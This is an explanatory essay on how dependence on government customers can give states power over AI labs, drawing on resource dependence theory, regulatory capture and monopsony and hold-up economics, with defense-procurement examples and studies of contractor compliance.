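# Resource dependence and customer capture: AI labs that sell to governments

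## How dependence on a customer becomes power over a supplier

Resource dependence is an organization's need for something that another organization controls, and that need gives the other organization power over it. A steelmaker with one large customer cannot easily refuse that customer's terms. A factory with only one source of steel likewise cannot easily refuse the steelmaker's. Sociologists developed this idea into a theory of organizations in the 1960s and 1970s. Scholars of regulation study a related problem, capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Economists study another, monopsony, a market with a single buyer, who can lower the price by buying less.

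This also applies to a fairly new kind of supplier, AI labs, which develop the most capable AI models and sell them to governments, including their armed forces. Unlike most customers, a government also decides which chips may cross its borders and can ease or obstruct the building of data centers, and its leaders can publicly back a company or turn against it.

A hypothetical lab takes its first government contract as a sideline. As the contract grows, the lab hires staff with security clearances, builds a version of its model for classified networks and begins to count on the income. An official then asks the lab, without making any threat, to drop a rule from its usage policy, the document that lists what customers may not do with the model. Five years earlier, the lab's managers would have refused immediately. Now they may hesitate, because refusing could put that income at risk.

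### Emerson's rule

Most answers start from *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a short sociology article written mainly with small groups in mind. Emerson described power as a property of the relation between two parties and derived it from what each needs from the other. He complained that researchers instead treated power as something a person or group has. Someone who dominates one neighbor may take orders from another, so calling a person powerful is meaningless without saying over whom.

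Call the government A and the lab B. B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants the things A can provide. It shrinks with how easily B can get those things elsewhere, after counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's rule equates the two, and it runs in both directions:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

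So the lab also has power over the government, to the extent that officials want its model and cannot get a comparable one elsewhere.

Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather not do. A lab and a ministry can therefore work together for years without conflict while the ministry's power grows unnoticed. The power also extends beyond the area where it arose. Emerson's example is a person who depends on another for love and respect, and whom the other then draws into crime. Similarly, a lab that depends on a ministry for revenue may find it hard to disregard the ministry's wishes about the lab's usage policy, public statements or other customers.

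When dependence is unequal, Emerson expected the stronger party to test its advantage and the weaker one to adjust. One adjustment is cost reduction, in which the weaker party's values change so that compliance hurts less. Emerson's example is a young woman with a strict upbringing who badly wants to date, and whose occasional companion makes sexual advances. She can revise her morals and rationalize the change. That spares her the pain of this demand, but he remains as powerful as before and can make further demands. Mission drift, a gradual move away from an organization's stated purpose, can be cost reduction on a larger scale when staff come to see work they once considered off limits as a duty, so the customer's request no longer troubles them.

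The weaker party can also change the dependence itself, which Emerson called balancing. He described four ways to do it. Our lab can come to want the government's business less. It can find other customers. It can make the government value the relationship more, which in Emerson's groups usually meant giving the stronger party status. Or it can join with other labs so that the government has no other supplier, as workers do when they form a union. Which of these happens depends on the circumstances, and Emerson offered no general prediction. The article's evidence was limited to two experiments, in which people conformed more to a group when they cared more about it and less when other groups accepted them.

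### What makes one organization depend on another

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) extended the rule from people to organizations in *The External Control of Organizations*. Their central claim was that who provides an organization's resources explains its conduct better than what its managers want. They broke dependence down into how important the resource is, how much discretion its controller has over it, and how few alternatives there are.

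The importance of an exchange depends on its magnitude and its criticality, and often one is high while the other is low. Magnitude is the share of an organization's inputs or sales that the exchange accounts for. Criticality is how badly the organization would fare without the resource, whatever its share of the budget. Electricity, for example, is a small expense for most offices, but most couldn't operate without it. A contract worth two percent of a lab's revenue could likewise be critical if other customers treat it as a seal of approval. Even a contract worth twenty percent might not be critical if private demand would replace the lost revenue within three months.

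Discretion is the freedom to decide who gets the resource and on what terms. Jaquette again uses the example of the electric company in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, a set of university lecture slides. Every organization needs the company's product, but the company cannot simply refuse to sell, so that need gives it little power over them. A government has similarly little power over a supplier if purchasing rules oblige it to take the best bid, but it has more if ministers can pick or drop suppliers.

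Dependence alone does not guarantee obedience. Pfeffer and Salancik listed ten conditions that favor an organization's giving in to an outside demand. With a supplier as the organization and a customer making the demand, they run as follows:

1. The supplier knows what the customer wants.
2. It receives some resource from that customer.
3. The resource is critical to its operations, or a large part of them.
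4. The customer controls who gets the resource or how they may use it, and the supplier has no other source.
5. The supplier does not itself control anything that the customer needs in order to operate and survive.
6. The customer can observe what the supplier does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Compliance would not clash with the demands of others on whom the supplier also depends.
8. The supplier has no control over what the customer demands or how the customer expresses it.
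9. The supplier is able to do what the customer asks.
10. The supplier wants to survive.

Some of these are less trivial than they look. The sixth can fail for AI because a customer may struggle to tell whether a model is performing below its ability. The seventh fails whenever a lab's engineers or foreign customers object to what its government wants. The eighth fails when a supplier helps write the specification. On the last, most refusals do not threaten a company's survival, and a lab with plenty of other revenue can survive losing a contract.

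Pfeffer and Salancik saw an organization as a shifting coalition of groups, and expected influence to go to the groups that secure the resources it most needs. Jaquette observed this at the University of Arizona, where federal research money in science and engineering was the largest source of revenue and prestige, and professors in those fields had more say than their colleagues. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the evidence, adds that a group with influence tries to keep it, partly by steering what the organization pays attention to. In Pfeffer and Salancik's book, outside control works mainly through executive succession. The distribution of power affects who gets the top jobs, and those people then make the decisions. In the imagined lab, the head of government sales now attends the meeting on the usage policy, and perhaps chairs it, without any official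 having to arrange it.

In Nienhüser's account of the argument, an organization that makes a first concession gives up some freedom of action and also attracts more demands, because outsiders judge their chances of success by what worked last time.

### How a dependent organization can respond

At least half of Pfeffer and Salancik's book is a catalog of ways to manage dependence. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarize it as advice that managers should choose the least constraining arrangement that still reduces uncertainty and dependence. Finding a second source or buyer barely constrains a company. Joining a trade association constrains it a little, an alliance somewhat more, and a merger most of all. Nearly all of the catalog concerns relations between companies, and several of the methods work differently when the other party is a state.

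| Response | What the supplier does | When the customer is a state |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Buys its customer, a rival, or a company in another line of business | It cannot buy the state, but it can absorb rivals or diversify |
| Alliance or joint venture | Shares research, licenses or equity with another organization | Mostly an option with other suppliers |
| Board appointment | Gives a seat to someone from the customer's side | Former officials and legislators take the seat |
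| Political action | Seeks laws that loosen the dependence | The lawmaker belongs to the same state as the customer |
| Executive succession | Installs leaders who can handle the main outside problem | Leaders whom officials trust gain an edge |

Political action is an awkward option for a lab that sells to governments. Scott and Davis describe in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* how a company that depends on another company can turn to the state for relief, through campaign contributions, lobbying, and exchanging staff with the relevant agencies. If the lab depends on the state itself, it has to seek help from one branch against another, such as from the legislature or the courts against the ministry.

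The evidence on these responses is uneven. Scott and Davis report that industries doing more business with government were more likely to diversify into others, which fits the theory, though they call the evidence rather indirect. Board seats have a mixed record. The idea of using them to win support goes back to Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency that brought local interests into its decisions in return for their support. Yet fewer than five percent of large American corporations in the 1990s had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board, because such a person would learn too much before the next price negotiation. Davis and Cobb cite work by Amy Hillman, who found more former politicians on the boards of companies in heavily regulated industries, with some sign of better financial results.

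An organization can also stay dependent and evade the demand. Pfeffer and Salancik's tactics for this include restricting information, hiding a controversial action and blaming somebody else for it. Christine Oliver's 1991 article *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* orders five responses from the least to the most active resistance: acquiescence; compromise; avoidance, which means concealing nonconformity or leaving the field in which the demand applies; defiance, which ranges from ignoring a demand to attacking its source; and manipulation, which means trying to co-opt or control whoever is making the demand. Oliver expected acquiescence when compliance promises legitimacy or money and when the organization depends heavily on whoever applies the pressure. She expected resistance to be more likely when several outsiders want incompatible things, because satisfying one means disappointing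 another.

This scale is useful for describing a company's behavior because most of what companies do is neither giving in nor refusing. A lab that accepts a contract term but keeps control of the technical safeguards has compromised. A lab that hands the sensitive work to a partner company may be avoiding the demand.

### Lopsided dependence and mutual dependence

Emerson noticed that two parties still have power over each other when their relation is balanced. Two casual friends may be as evenly matched as two people who cannot live without each other, but the second pair have far more control over each other. Emerson therefore defined power advantage as the difference between the two parties' dependence, and cohesion as the average. Later writers mostly used only power advantage.

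Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, separated power imbalance, the gap between two parties' dependence on each other, from mutual dependence, the sum. Davis and Cobb's stock example, General Motors and the body maker Fisher Body, helps to show why. General Motors could not readily buy car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. In invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, Fisher's dependence on General Motors might be 10 and General Motors' dependence on Fisher 8. For a maker of floor mats that sells a modest part of its output to General Motors, the numbers might be 3 and 1. The gap is 2 in each pair, so the pairs look alike if only power imbalance is measured, but the sums are 18 and 4. A quarrel with Fisher would stop General Motors' assembly line, while a quarrel over floor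 mats would be a minor problem for its purchasing department.

The separation turned out to matter in the data. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. In the original theory both belonged to a single notion of interdependence, so their effects could cancel out. The explanation is that a merger needs two willing parties. The weaker company would gladly absorb the source of its troubles, while the stronger one has no wish to give up a good position. (General Motors did complete its purchase of Fisher, in 1926. One case proves little, but it is on the right side.)

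The same reasoning applies to any change in terms that needs the stronger party's consent, even though a government and a lab are unlikely to merge, short of nationalization. A lab that needs the government much more than the government needs it has a strong reason to seek better terms but little power to get them. If a break would badly hurt both sides, both have a reason to reach an agreement.

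High mutual dependence can also make a relationship work better. Gulati and Sytch (2007) surveyed the purchasing relationships of two large American carmakers. When carmaker and supplier depended heavily on each other, the relationship performed better for the carmaker, partly because the two worked together more and exchanged better information. When the carmaker had more power than the supplier, its results were worse, contrary to what the researchers had expected from the standard argument about power. When the supplier had more power, the carmaker's results did not measurably change. The study covers only car parts and the buyer's side, so it cannot show how suppliers fare, but it gives some reason to doubt that a dominant customer benefits from pressing its advantage.

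### A theory or a metaphor

Casciaro and Piskorski opened their article by complaining that resource dependence theory was widely cited but rarely tested, and had become an appealing metaphor. Pfeffer also wrote, in the introduction to the 2003 edition, that the theory had become a metaphorical statement about organizations.

Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, checked the complaint by examining 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011. Of these, 1,442 cited it in passing without engaging with the theory, usually to say that power or resources matter. Only 88, about one in twenty, tested its arguments.

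The early tests had faults too. Davis and Cobb point out that much of the original evidence compared industries, although the theory is about single organizations, and a pattern among groups may not hold for their members. They cite American census data in which states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were on average less literate than the native-born. Pfeffer and Salancik had also reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, a practice American law has forbidden since 1914. The firms were counted as competitors only because the industry categories were so broad. One category included both the drug company Merck and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams.

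In reply, Wry and colleagues argue that the theory has held up when researchers did test it. Studies broadly supported its predictions about mergers, alliances and the replacement of executives, and gave mixed results only for those about boards. Nienhüser, who reviewed the evidence some years earlier, also judged the theory well confirmed. Wry and colleagues add that scholars have neglected its most distinctive idea, that an organization faces conflicting demands from many outsiders at once.

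The reply is fair, but it is only limited help with AI labs because most of the tests concern what organizations do to escape or manage dependence: whom they buy, ally with or appoint. Far fewer studies address whether a dependent supplier changes its conduct because a customer wants it to. The best known, Salancik's study of how defense contractors responded to a federal hiring policy, is nearly 50 years old. Despite the favorable verdict, Nienhüser notes that the book describes and illustrates the possible responses but never derives when an organization will comply and when it will evade.

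A related danger is that, with ten conditions, a determined reader can always explain away a supplier's refusal by finding one that was missing. The list can be used to test the theory only if the reader settles which conditions held before looking at what the supplier did. Evidence against the theory would include a lab that refuses when all ten are present, or one that gives way when the government controls nothing it needs.

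### Capture

Resource dependence explains why a supplier might act against its wishes. Apart from Emerson's remarks on cost reduction, it explains less about how a supplier comes to want what the customer wants. The literature on capture covers this possibility at length, though usually in government agencies.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state can help an industry in ways no private party can, by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. In return, the industry provides votes and money. It usually wins because each company in it has a great deal at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to make the regulation worth opposing. Part of Stigler's evidence was the weight limits that American states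 set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers, who wanted heavy trucks, were powerful, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

Capture then became an easy accusation, since any rule that pleased an industry could count as proof. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. In their view, a researcher must first define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The researcher must also have evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also separated strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where industry influence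 reduces a regulation's benefit but doesn't eliminate it.

James Kwak's chapter in the same volume makes the last requirement harder to meet. Kwak asked why American financial regulators before the 2008 crisis saw the world so much as bankers did, when few of them had taken anything like a bribe. His answer was cultural capture, in which officials lean toward the views of people they identify with, look up to or know, without any payment or threat. This influence is hard to prove, because an official won over through friendship looks much like one persuaded by a good argument, and may be unable to say which happened.

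In Stigler's account, companies capture the state. Customer capture runs the other way, so that a supplier's aims and judgment come to serve a dominant customer, here the state, instead of the supplier's own stated purpose. The supplier can still capture the state, and in procurement this is called buyer capture, where a supplier bends the purchasing agency's decisions to the supplier's interest. Both can happen at once. A lab that sends its engineers to work in a ministry may be influencing the ministry's judgment, or the lab's own judgment may be shifting to suit the ministry.

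The reversal also removes the standard for judging capture. A regulator has a legal duty to the public, which capture betrays. A lab has no such duty and may change its purpose, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to speak for the public interest. Customer capture is therefore not wrong by definition. It damages the independence of the lab's judgment, which matters to the extent that other people rely on the lab to refuse certain uses of its models. The natural standard is what the lab committed to before the customer became important, in its charter, its usage policy, and its promises to staff and investors.

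Carpenter and Moss's standard applies fairly directly to AI labs. Showing capture would require a dated commitment, repeated changes to it that favor the government, and a record that officials wanted those changes and acted to get them, for example by drafting a contract, issuing a warning or delaying an approval. A comparison with labs that have no government business would also help. If those labs rewrote their policies in the same way in the same year, the cause is probably something else, such as competition or a war that changed many people's minds.

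Cultural capture of a lab would leave fewer documents than open pressure, since nobody has to demand anything. The evidence would be indirect: staff moving back and forth between lab and ministry, managers defending the government's position in the government's own terms, and exceptions granted before anyone asks. A lab that accepts a contract term under protest has yielded to power but has not been captured, because it still holds its own opinion of the term. It would probably return to its old policy once the contract ends, while a captured lab would probably keep the new policy and defend it. A lab that had honestly changed its mind would do the same, so keeping the policy isn't proof of capture.

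## One buyer, few suppliers: the economics of selling to the state

Monopsony theory deals with the price a supplier gets when there is only one buyer. It is narrower than theories of resource dependence and capture, which deal with what a supplier does and comes to believe. But it is more exact, because economists can work out how far a lone buyer can push the price down and which suppliers can resist.

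### What a single buyer does to the price

A monopsonist buys everything a market produces, so it has to offer a higher price to get more, whereas someone buying a loaf of bread has no effect on the price of bread. The usual textbook case, as in McGraw Hill's *Monopsony*, is an employer with no rivals who must raise wages to hire more workers. A government buying armored vehicles from many small makers would be in the same position, because the makers with the lowest costs would sell at a low price and the others would sell only at a higher one.

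Write p(Q) for the price at which suppliers will deliver Q units. The buyer spends p(Q) × Q in total, and one more unit raises that sum by the marginal outlay:

marginal outlay = p + Q × p′(Q)

Here p pays for the extra unit itself. The other term is the increase in price, p′(Q), times all the units the buyer could otherwise have had more cheaply. A buyer does best to continue as long as another unit's marginal value, MV, exceeds what it adds to the bill, which is the rule in LibreTexts' *Monopsony*. The buyer therefore stops where MV = p + Q × p′(Q). Subtracting p from both sides and dividing by p gives

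(MV − p) / p = Q × p′(Q) / p = 1 / ε

where ε is the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage by which suppliers increase their output when the price rises by one percent.

Suppose that the supply price is 10 + Q and the buyer's marginal value is 100 − Q. If many buyers competed, they would bid the price up until it equaled the value of the last unit, at 45 units and a price of 55. A single buyer stops where marginal outlay, 10 + 2Q, equals marginal value, at 30 units and a price of 40. The thirtieth unit is worth 70 to this buyer. A thirty-first would be worth less than 70 but would add 71 to the total bill, taking it from 1,200 to 1,271, because the price of every unit would rise to 41. At 30 units, the gap between value and price is 30, or 0.75 of the price, which is the reciprocal of the supply elasticity of 4/3.

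| | Competing buyers | Single buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 45 | 30 |
| Price | 55 | 40 |
| Supplier surplus | 1,012.5 | 450 |
| Buyer surplus | 1,012.5 | 1,350 |
| Total surplus | 2,025 | 1,800 |

Suppliers lose 562.5 in surplus, which is what they receive beyond the least they would have accepted. The buyer gains only 337.5 of that. The remaining 225 goes to no one because suppliers don't make 15 units that would have been worth more than they cost.

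The gap between what a product is worth to a sole buyer and the price it pays depends on the elasticity of supply. Suppliers who can easily sell to somebody else withdraw quickly when the price falls, so elasticity is high. At an elasticity of 20, the gap is only five percent of the price. Suppliers whose factories have no other use stay and accept a lower price. This is close to Emerson's point that having alternatives reduces dependence, but economists can quantify the effect.

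### One buyer and one seller

Governments usually buy major weapons from suppliers large enough to bargain, unlike the small suppliers in the textbook model of monopsony. Smith (2022), in *Defence acquisition and procurement*, explains that developing a weapon costs so much, and makers learn so much as they build, that the average cost falls with every unit. The biggest producer can therefore undercut the rest, and a country often ends up with only one producer.

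Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. With the same figures as before, but a single company doing all the production, each extra unit costs the company 10 + Q. The two sides together gain the most by trading 45 units, which cost 1,462.5 to make and are worth 3,487.5 to the buyer. Any total payment between those sums, or an average price between 32.5 and 77.5 a unit, leaves both better off than no deal. Costs and values don't determine where in that range the price will fall. According to Smith, that depends on things like how much each side would lose by failing to agree.

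A strong buyer can even be useful in such a market. In *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, Demirer and Rubens (2025) modeled bargaining between companies at successive stages of production and found that either side's power can reduce trade, depending on how elastic supply is relative to final demand. In an earlier version, they also showed that at one level of buyer power, the buyer's monopsony power and the seller's monopoly power cancel out, and the two trade the efficient amount.

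Each side of the defense market tends to describe the other as in control. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Monopsony* (1973) describes a government with wide powers to dictate how companies bid for, design and deliver its technology, though the association is the American manufacturers' trade group and had an obvious interest in saying so. Smith points out that a sole national supplier also has great leverage when voters would not accept buying abroad. State ownership doesn't necessarily give the government control, because a state-owned arms company can end up controlling the state. Smith thinks a government may have more control over private companies, since it can use its position as sole buyer without being responsible for them.

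### Hold-up

A supplier can walk away from a bad offer before it builds anything, but afterward it may own equipment that only one customer wants. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by switching customers.

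Economists call this hold-up. One side renegotiates after the other has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. This can happen even in a market that was competitive at the outset. Dozens of press owners might have competed for the publisher's business before one of them installed a press. Klein and colleagues credit Oliver Williamson with identifying this kind of opportunism, in which the parties have few alternatives after the contract begins even if they had many before.

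A simpler case shows the size of the loss. A supplier spends 60 on a plant that would be worth 10 to anyone else. Filling the order costs another 20, and the order is worth 100 to the buyer. Before building, the supplier needs a price of at least 80 to cover both costs. Suppose the two bargain only after the plant is built. If the talks fail, the supplier has a plant worth 10 and the buyer has nothing. If they succeed, the two share 80 after the cost of filling the order, a gain of 70. Split evenly, that gain gives each side 35. The supplier then ends up with 45 after spending 20 to fill the order, so the price must be 65. Since it spent 60 on the plant, it loses 15.

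A supplier who expects this will not build the plant, so the two sides lose a deal that would have left them 20 better off together. Much depends on what the plant is worth to other customers. If that is s, the price under an even split is 60 + s/2, and the supplier breaks even when s is 40. In this example, then, a supplier can build without a contract and not lose money if the plant keeps at least two-thirds of its value with other customers.

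Klein and colleagues doubt that a long-term contract is enough protection, because nobody can write down every contingency and lawsuits are slow. The parties also rely on the threat of taking future business elsewhere. Where that isn't enough, one side may buy the other's equipment. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally do not. Suppliers can also insist on terms that make it expensive for the customer to leave. Smith recounts that the British government that took office in 2010 considered canceling two half-built aircraft carriers but found that this would cost more than finishing them.

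The buyer is exposed in the same way when it cannot replace the supplier. Suppose the buyer in the example has scrapped its old equipment and would now lose 60 without a deal. A deal is then worth 130 more to the pair than no deal. The supplier's half of that, 65, brings its take after running costs to 75 and the price to 95. It now makes a profit of 15 on the same plant and order that previously lost it 15. Klein and colleagues' press owner could also raise its price this way, by claiming breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs when the publisher needs the next day's paper printed.

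In defense, the winner of a competition gains the designs and know-how that any replacement would need. A company can therefore bid low to win and expect to recover the money later. Smith notes that officials may accept an optimistic bid because it gets the project into the budget. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, a study in the *American Economic Review*, found a pattern consistent with this in American defense contracts. Where a rule required agencies to advertise a contract, more companies bid and the winning price fell, but overruns and delays got worse. A low winning bid is therefore poor evidence that the government has used its power well.

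### A customer that also makes the rules

A defense ministry has many more ways to influence its suppliers than a textbook monopsonist, which can only buy less. It often pays for the research, decides which foreign customers the supplier may sell to, helps market the product to them and sometimes owns the company. It also has some say over how many suppliers there are, through the competitions it runs and the mergers it allows.

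The government can also inspect a supplier's books. In *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*, Neenan (2023) of the Congressional Research Service writes that Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 to stop contractors from overcharging. A company negotiating a large contract without competitors (above $2 million in 2023) must certify that its cost data are accurate, complete and current. If the data are defective, the company may have to repay part of the money. This matters because much of the Pentagon's spending goes to contracts awarded without competition. Smith cites Pentagon figures for 2021 in which 90 percent of contracts followed a competition, but only 52 percent of the money did. For major weapons the rate was between 15 and 40 percent.

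Divisions within the government weaken these powers. *Economic Incentives in the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson 1994) covers incentive problems inside the government as well as those between the government and companies. The armed services compete for money, the finance ministry wants to spend less of it, and legislators want jobs in their districts. Staff turnover weakens the buyer further, because the company's negotiators are likely to stay much longer than the government's officials. In a set of British projects that Smith cites, the median project ran for 77 months, while the median official in charge had been in the post for 22.

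Suppliers can exploit these divisions. *Defense Monopoly*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that companies quickly close surplus commercial production lines but keep surplus weapon lines open by lobbying, mainly in Congress, rather than by persuading the military.

### Who bears the risk

How the government pays also affects what sort of company the supplier becomes. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers for an agreed sum, keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the allowable costs and adds a fee. Suppose both sides expect a job to cost 100 and earn the supplier 10 in profit. If it costs 130, the supplier loses 20 under a fixed-price contract, but under cost-plus with a fixed fee it still earns 10 and the government pays 140. If the supplier does the job for 80, it earns 30 under a fixed-price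 contract and 10 under cost-plus.

A fixed price therefore rewards contractors for keeping costs down, while cost-plus insures them against overruns. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* notes that a fixed price may be unsuitable when nobody can predict the cost or the work is technically complex, as is the case with most new weapons. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, added a political reason for using cost-plus. The armed services could in principle have offered large profits to companies willing to take large risks, but Congress and the public object to large profits. Cost-plus with a fixed fee removed the risk and kept the profit moderate.

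Williamson argued that these contracts also changed the companies. Hiring another engineer costs the contractor almost nothing, because the government pays. Officials award new contracts partly based on a company's staff and plant, so each extra engineer improves its chances of winning the next one. The contractor therefore hoards people and equipment suited to government work, and does in-house what an outside specialist could do more cheaply. Cost overruns hardly hurt its reputation, since it can usually attribute them to changes in requirements or technology.

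Fixed prices have their own problem, because the government may not honor them. In 1964 the British public learned that the electronics company Ferranti had made a profit of £5.7 million on a £12 million fixed-price contract for the guidance system of the Bloodhound missile. After an outcry, the company had to pay back part of the profit. Smith recalls that an earlier cost-plus contract with Ferranti had run to twenty times its original estimate without any outcry. Suppliers therefore had reason not to be too efficient. The supplier may also fail to keep to the fixed price. BAE Systems took over a 1997 fixed-price contract for Astute submarines, ran far over budget and renegotiated it in 2003. The company wrote down its profits by £750 million, and the forecast cost of the first three boats eventually rose from £2.2 billion to £3.5 billion.

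In *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, Rogerson (1992) argues that a powerful buyer might let its suppliers earn more than their costs as a prize for innovation. When there is no competition, officials set the price from expected production costs plus a profit that they calculate from regulations. If the price covered only the suppliers' costs, they would have little reason to innovate. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) describes how a company collects the prize. The company wins a competition to develop a weapon and then receives a series of fixed-price production contracts. When it finds savings, it keeps them for a while because officials negotiate the next contract before they have seen the costs of the last one.

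The prize works only if the government can still take it away, for example by ending production early or bringing in a second manufacturer. Dominy and colleagues found no direct evidence that competitions of this kind drive the price down to cost. A contractor's high profits could therefore mean either that a strong buyer is paying for innovation or that a weak one has no choice, depending on whether officials could credibly have cut the company off.

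On April 30, 2026, Executive Order 14402 made fixed-price contracts the default across the American government, as Koses explained in *Support of Executive Order 14402*, a memo to federal purchasing staff. The FAR Council, which oversees federal purchasing rules, told agencies to require written justification for most other contracts above certain values, including $100 million for the Defense Department. If officials enforce this, suppliers will carry more of the risk on unproven technology.

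### Why an AI model is not a fighter aircraft

A fighter jet has very few possible buyers, and the maker's own government can veto sales to most of them. An AI lab, by contrast, trains a model once and sells access to millions of people and companies. The government is one more customer, and usually not the largest. If officials offer too little, the lab can use the same chips to serve someone else. The supply the government faces is therefore very elastic, and by the monopsony formula it should get hardly any discount for being the government.

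Low prices alone would not show that a state has power over an AI lab, because the lab may have other reasons to offer them. Smith notes that a government purchase can signal quality and open other markets, so a company may find it worthwhile to bid low. A lab that lets ministries use its model almost for free may be doing so for the endorsement.

The hold-up problem is also smaller for a lab's main product. Training a model is extremely expensive, but the model keeps most of its value if one customer leaves, whereas a fighter maker that loses its government customer may have to write off the whole program. The model is like a version of the plant in the earlier example that would fetch nearly its full 60 elsewhere.

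Labs do make some investments specific to government customers, beyond the general-purpose model itself. For classified work, a lab or its cloud provider has to run the model on secure machines cut off from the public internet, get official approval for them and maintain them separately. A version trained on secret data or for a military task may be useless to other customers, or illegal to offer them. Staff need security clearances, which take time to get and which the government can refuse or withdraw. An engineer's clearance is of no use to the lab's private customers, though it might be to a rival contractor. These investments can be a small part of the lab's spending and still matter a great deal to the division that does the work, whose managers have the most to lose if the contract ends.

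The government becomes locked in too. Its staff learn to use one model, programmers build other software around it, and security officials spend months approving it. If only one lab is approved for a classified network, it is the sole supplier there until another is approved, however many competitors it has elsewhere. But changing models is much easier than changing aircraft. The US Air Force has flown the B-52 bomber since 1955 and hopes to keep flying it until 2050, while labs replace their leading models within a year or so. Each replacement gives a ministry another chance to switch, if it has kept a second lab approved.

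Pricing data is another difference. The rules on certified costs make exceptions for commercial products, so a lab that sells the government roughly what it sells the public may never have to show what its model costs to run. The ministry then has to judge the price mainly by what others pay, which it can't do for a custom model nobody else buys.

### What the theories predict

The three bodies of theory lead to seven predictions about a company that sells to its government. They will not all hold for the same company, because a state that cannot replace a supplier will struggle to hold down that supplier's prices.

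1. Resource dependence theory predicts that compliance rises with dependence, and it would be in trouble if suppliers with little government business gave way as often as those that live on it.
2. Under monopsony theory the buyer holds prices down, so a sole buyer that for years pays far more than costs and a reasonable reward for innovation would be evidence against it.
3. The economics of hold-up implies that suppliers specialize and then find exit costly, which would be wrong if contractors regularly moved their plant and staff to private customers at little loss.
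4. Both resource dependence and Stigler's theory of capture lead one to expect that suppliers invest in political influence, unless dependent suppliers turn out to lobby no more than other companies of their size.
5. Mutual dependence, or bilateral monopoly in the economists' terms, gives the state a reason to protect suppliers it cannot replace, and a government that let one collapse with no substitute ready would be a counterexample.
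6. Suppliers with alternatives diversify or refuse, again according to resource dependence theory, and a company with ample private revenue that still accepted every unwelcome term would count against this.
7. If theories of capture apply to customers, a supplier's stated aims shift toward the customer's, but not if its commitments stay the same as its government sales grow, or if companies without such sales change theirs just as much.

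## Do firms that sell more to government comply more? Studies of contractors

Researchers have tested the first of these predictions, that compliance rises with dependence, on several groups of American government contractors. Early studies covered hiring, and later ones covered taxes, financial reporting and wages. Companies with more government business tend to behave more as the government wants, but it is less clear that the business is the reason.

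### Replies to women looking for work

American presidents have used federal purchasing to change how companies treat their workers since 1941. That summer, the economist Jonathan Leonard recounts, the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass demonstration in Washington, and less than a week before the planned date Franklin Roosevelt barred federal contractors from discriminating. A 1965 order also required contractors to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote minority workers, and a 1967 amendment extended it to women. A contractor that disobeyed could lose its contracts.

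Gerald Salancik used this policy for the founding test of the theory, *Interorganizational dependence and responsiveness to affirmative action* (1979). He judged defense contractors' responsiveness by their replies to women seeking jobs. In their book, Pfeffer and Salancik report that positive replies correlated strongly with dependence on the government.

The study also took account of how visible a company was and whether it controlled scarce products. These factors correspond to two of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions, whether the customer can observe the supplier and whether the supplier controls something the customer needs. The theory therefore predicts that compliance will be highest in a visible company that depends on government orders for products other companies also make, and lowest in an obscure company whose product is irreplaceable.

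The government was using its purchases to influence something it was not buying, since whether a missile maker hires women does not affect how well its missiles work. This makes Salancik's study the closest match to the case of a state that wants more from an AI lab than software. Officials who ask for a model that runs without an internet connection are only specifying a product. Asking the lab to stop criticizing a policy, or to drop a rule that also binds its other customers, is more like the request Salancik studied.

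The contractors' situation differs from that of AI labs, though. A friendly reply to a job seeker takes little effort and commits the company to very little, so a customer needs little power to get one. Many people outside the government also wanted contractors to hire women, whereas a lab's engineers or foreign customers may object to what its government wants. And the policy covered contractors generally, so complying did not put a company behind its competitors.

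Pfeffer and Salancik describe a similar result from Israel, where the sacrifice was larger but hypothetical. Managers said how much of their return they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. The larger the government's share of a company's sales, the more its managers said they would give up.

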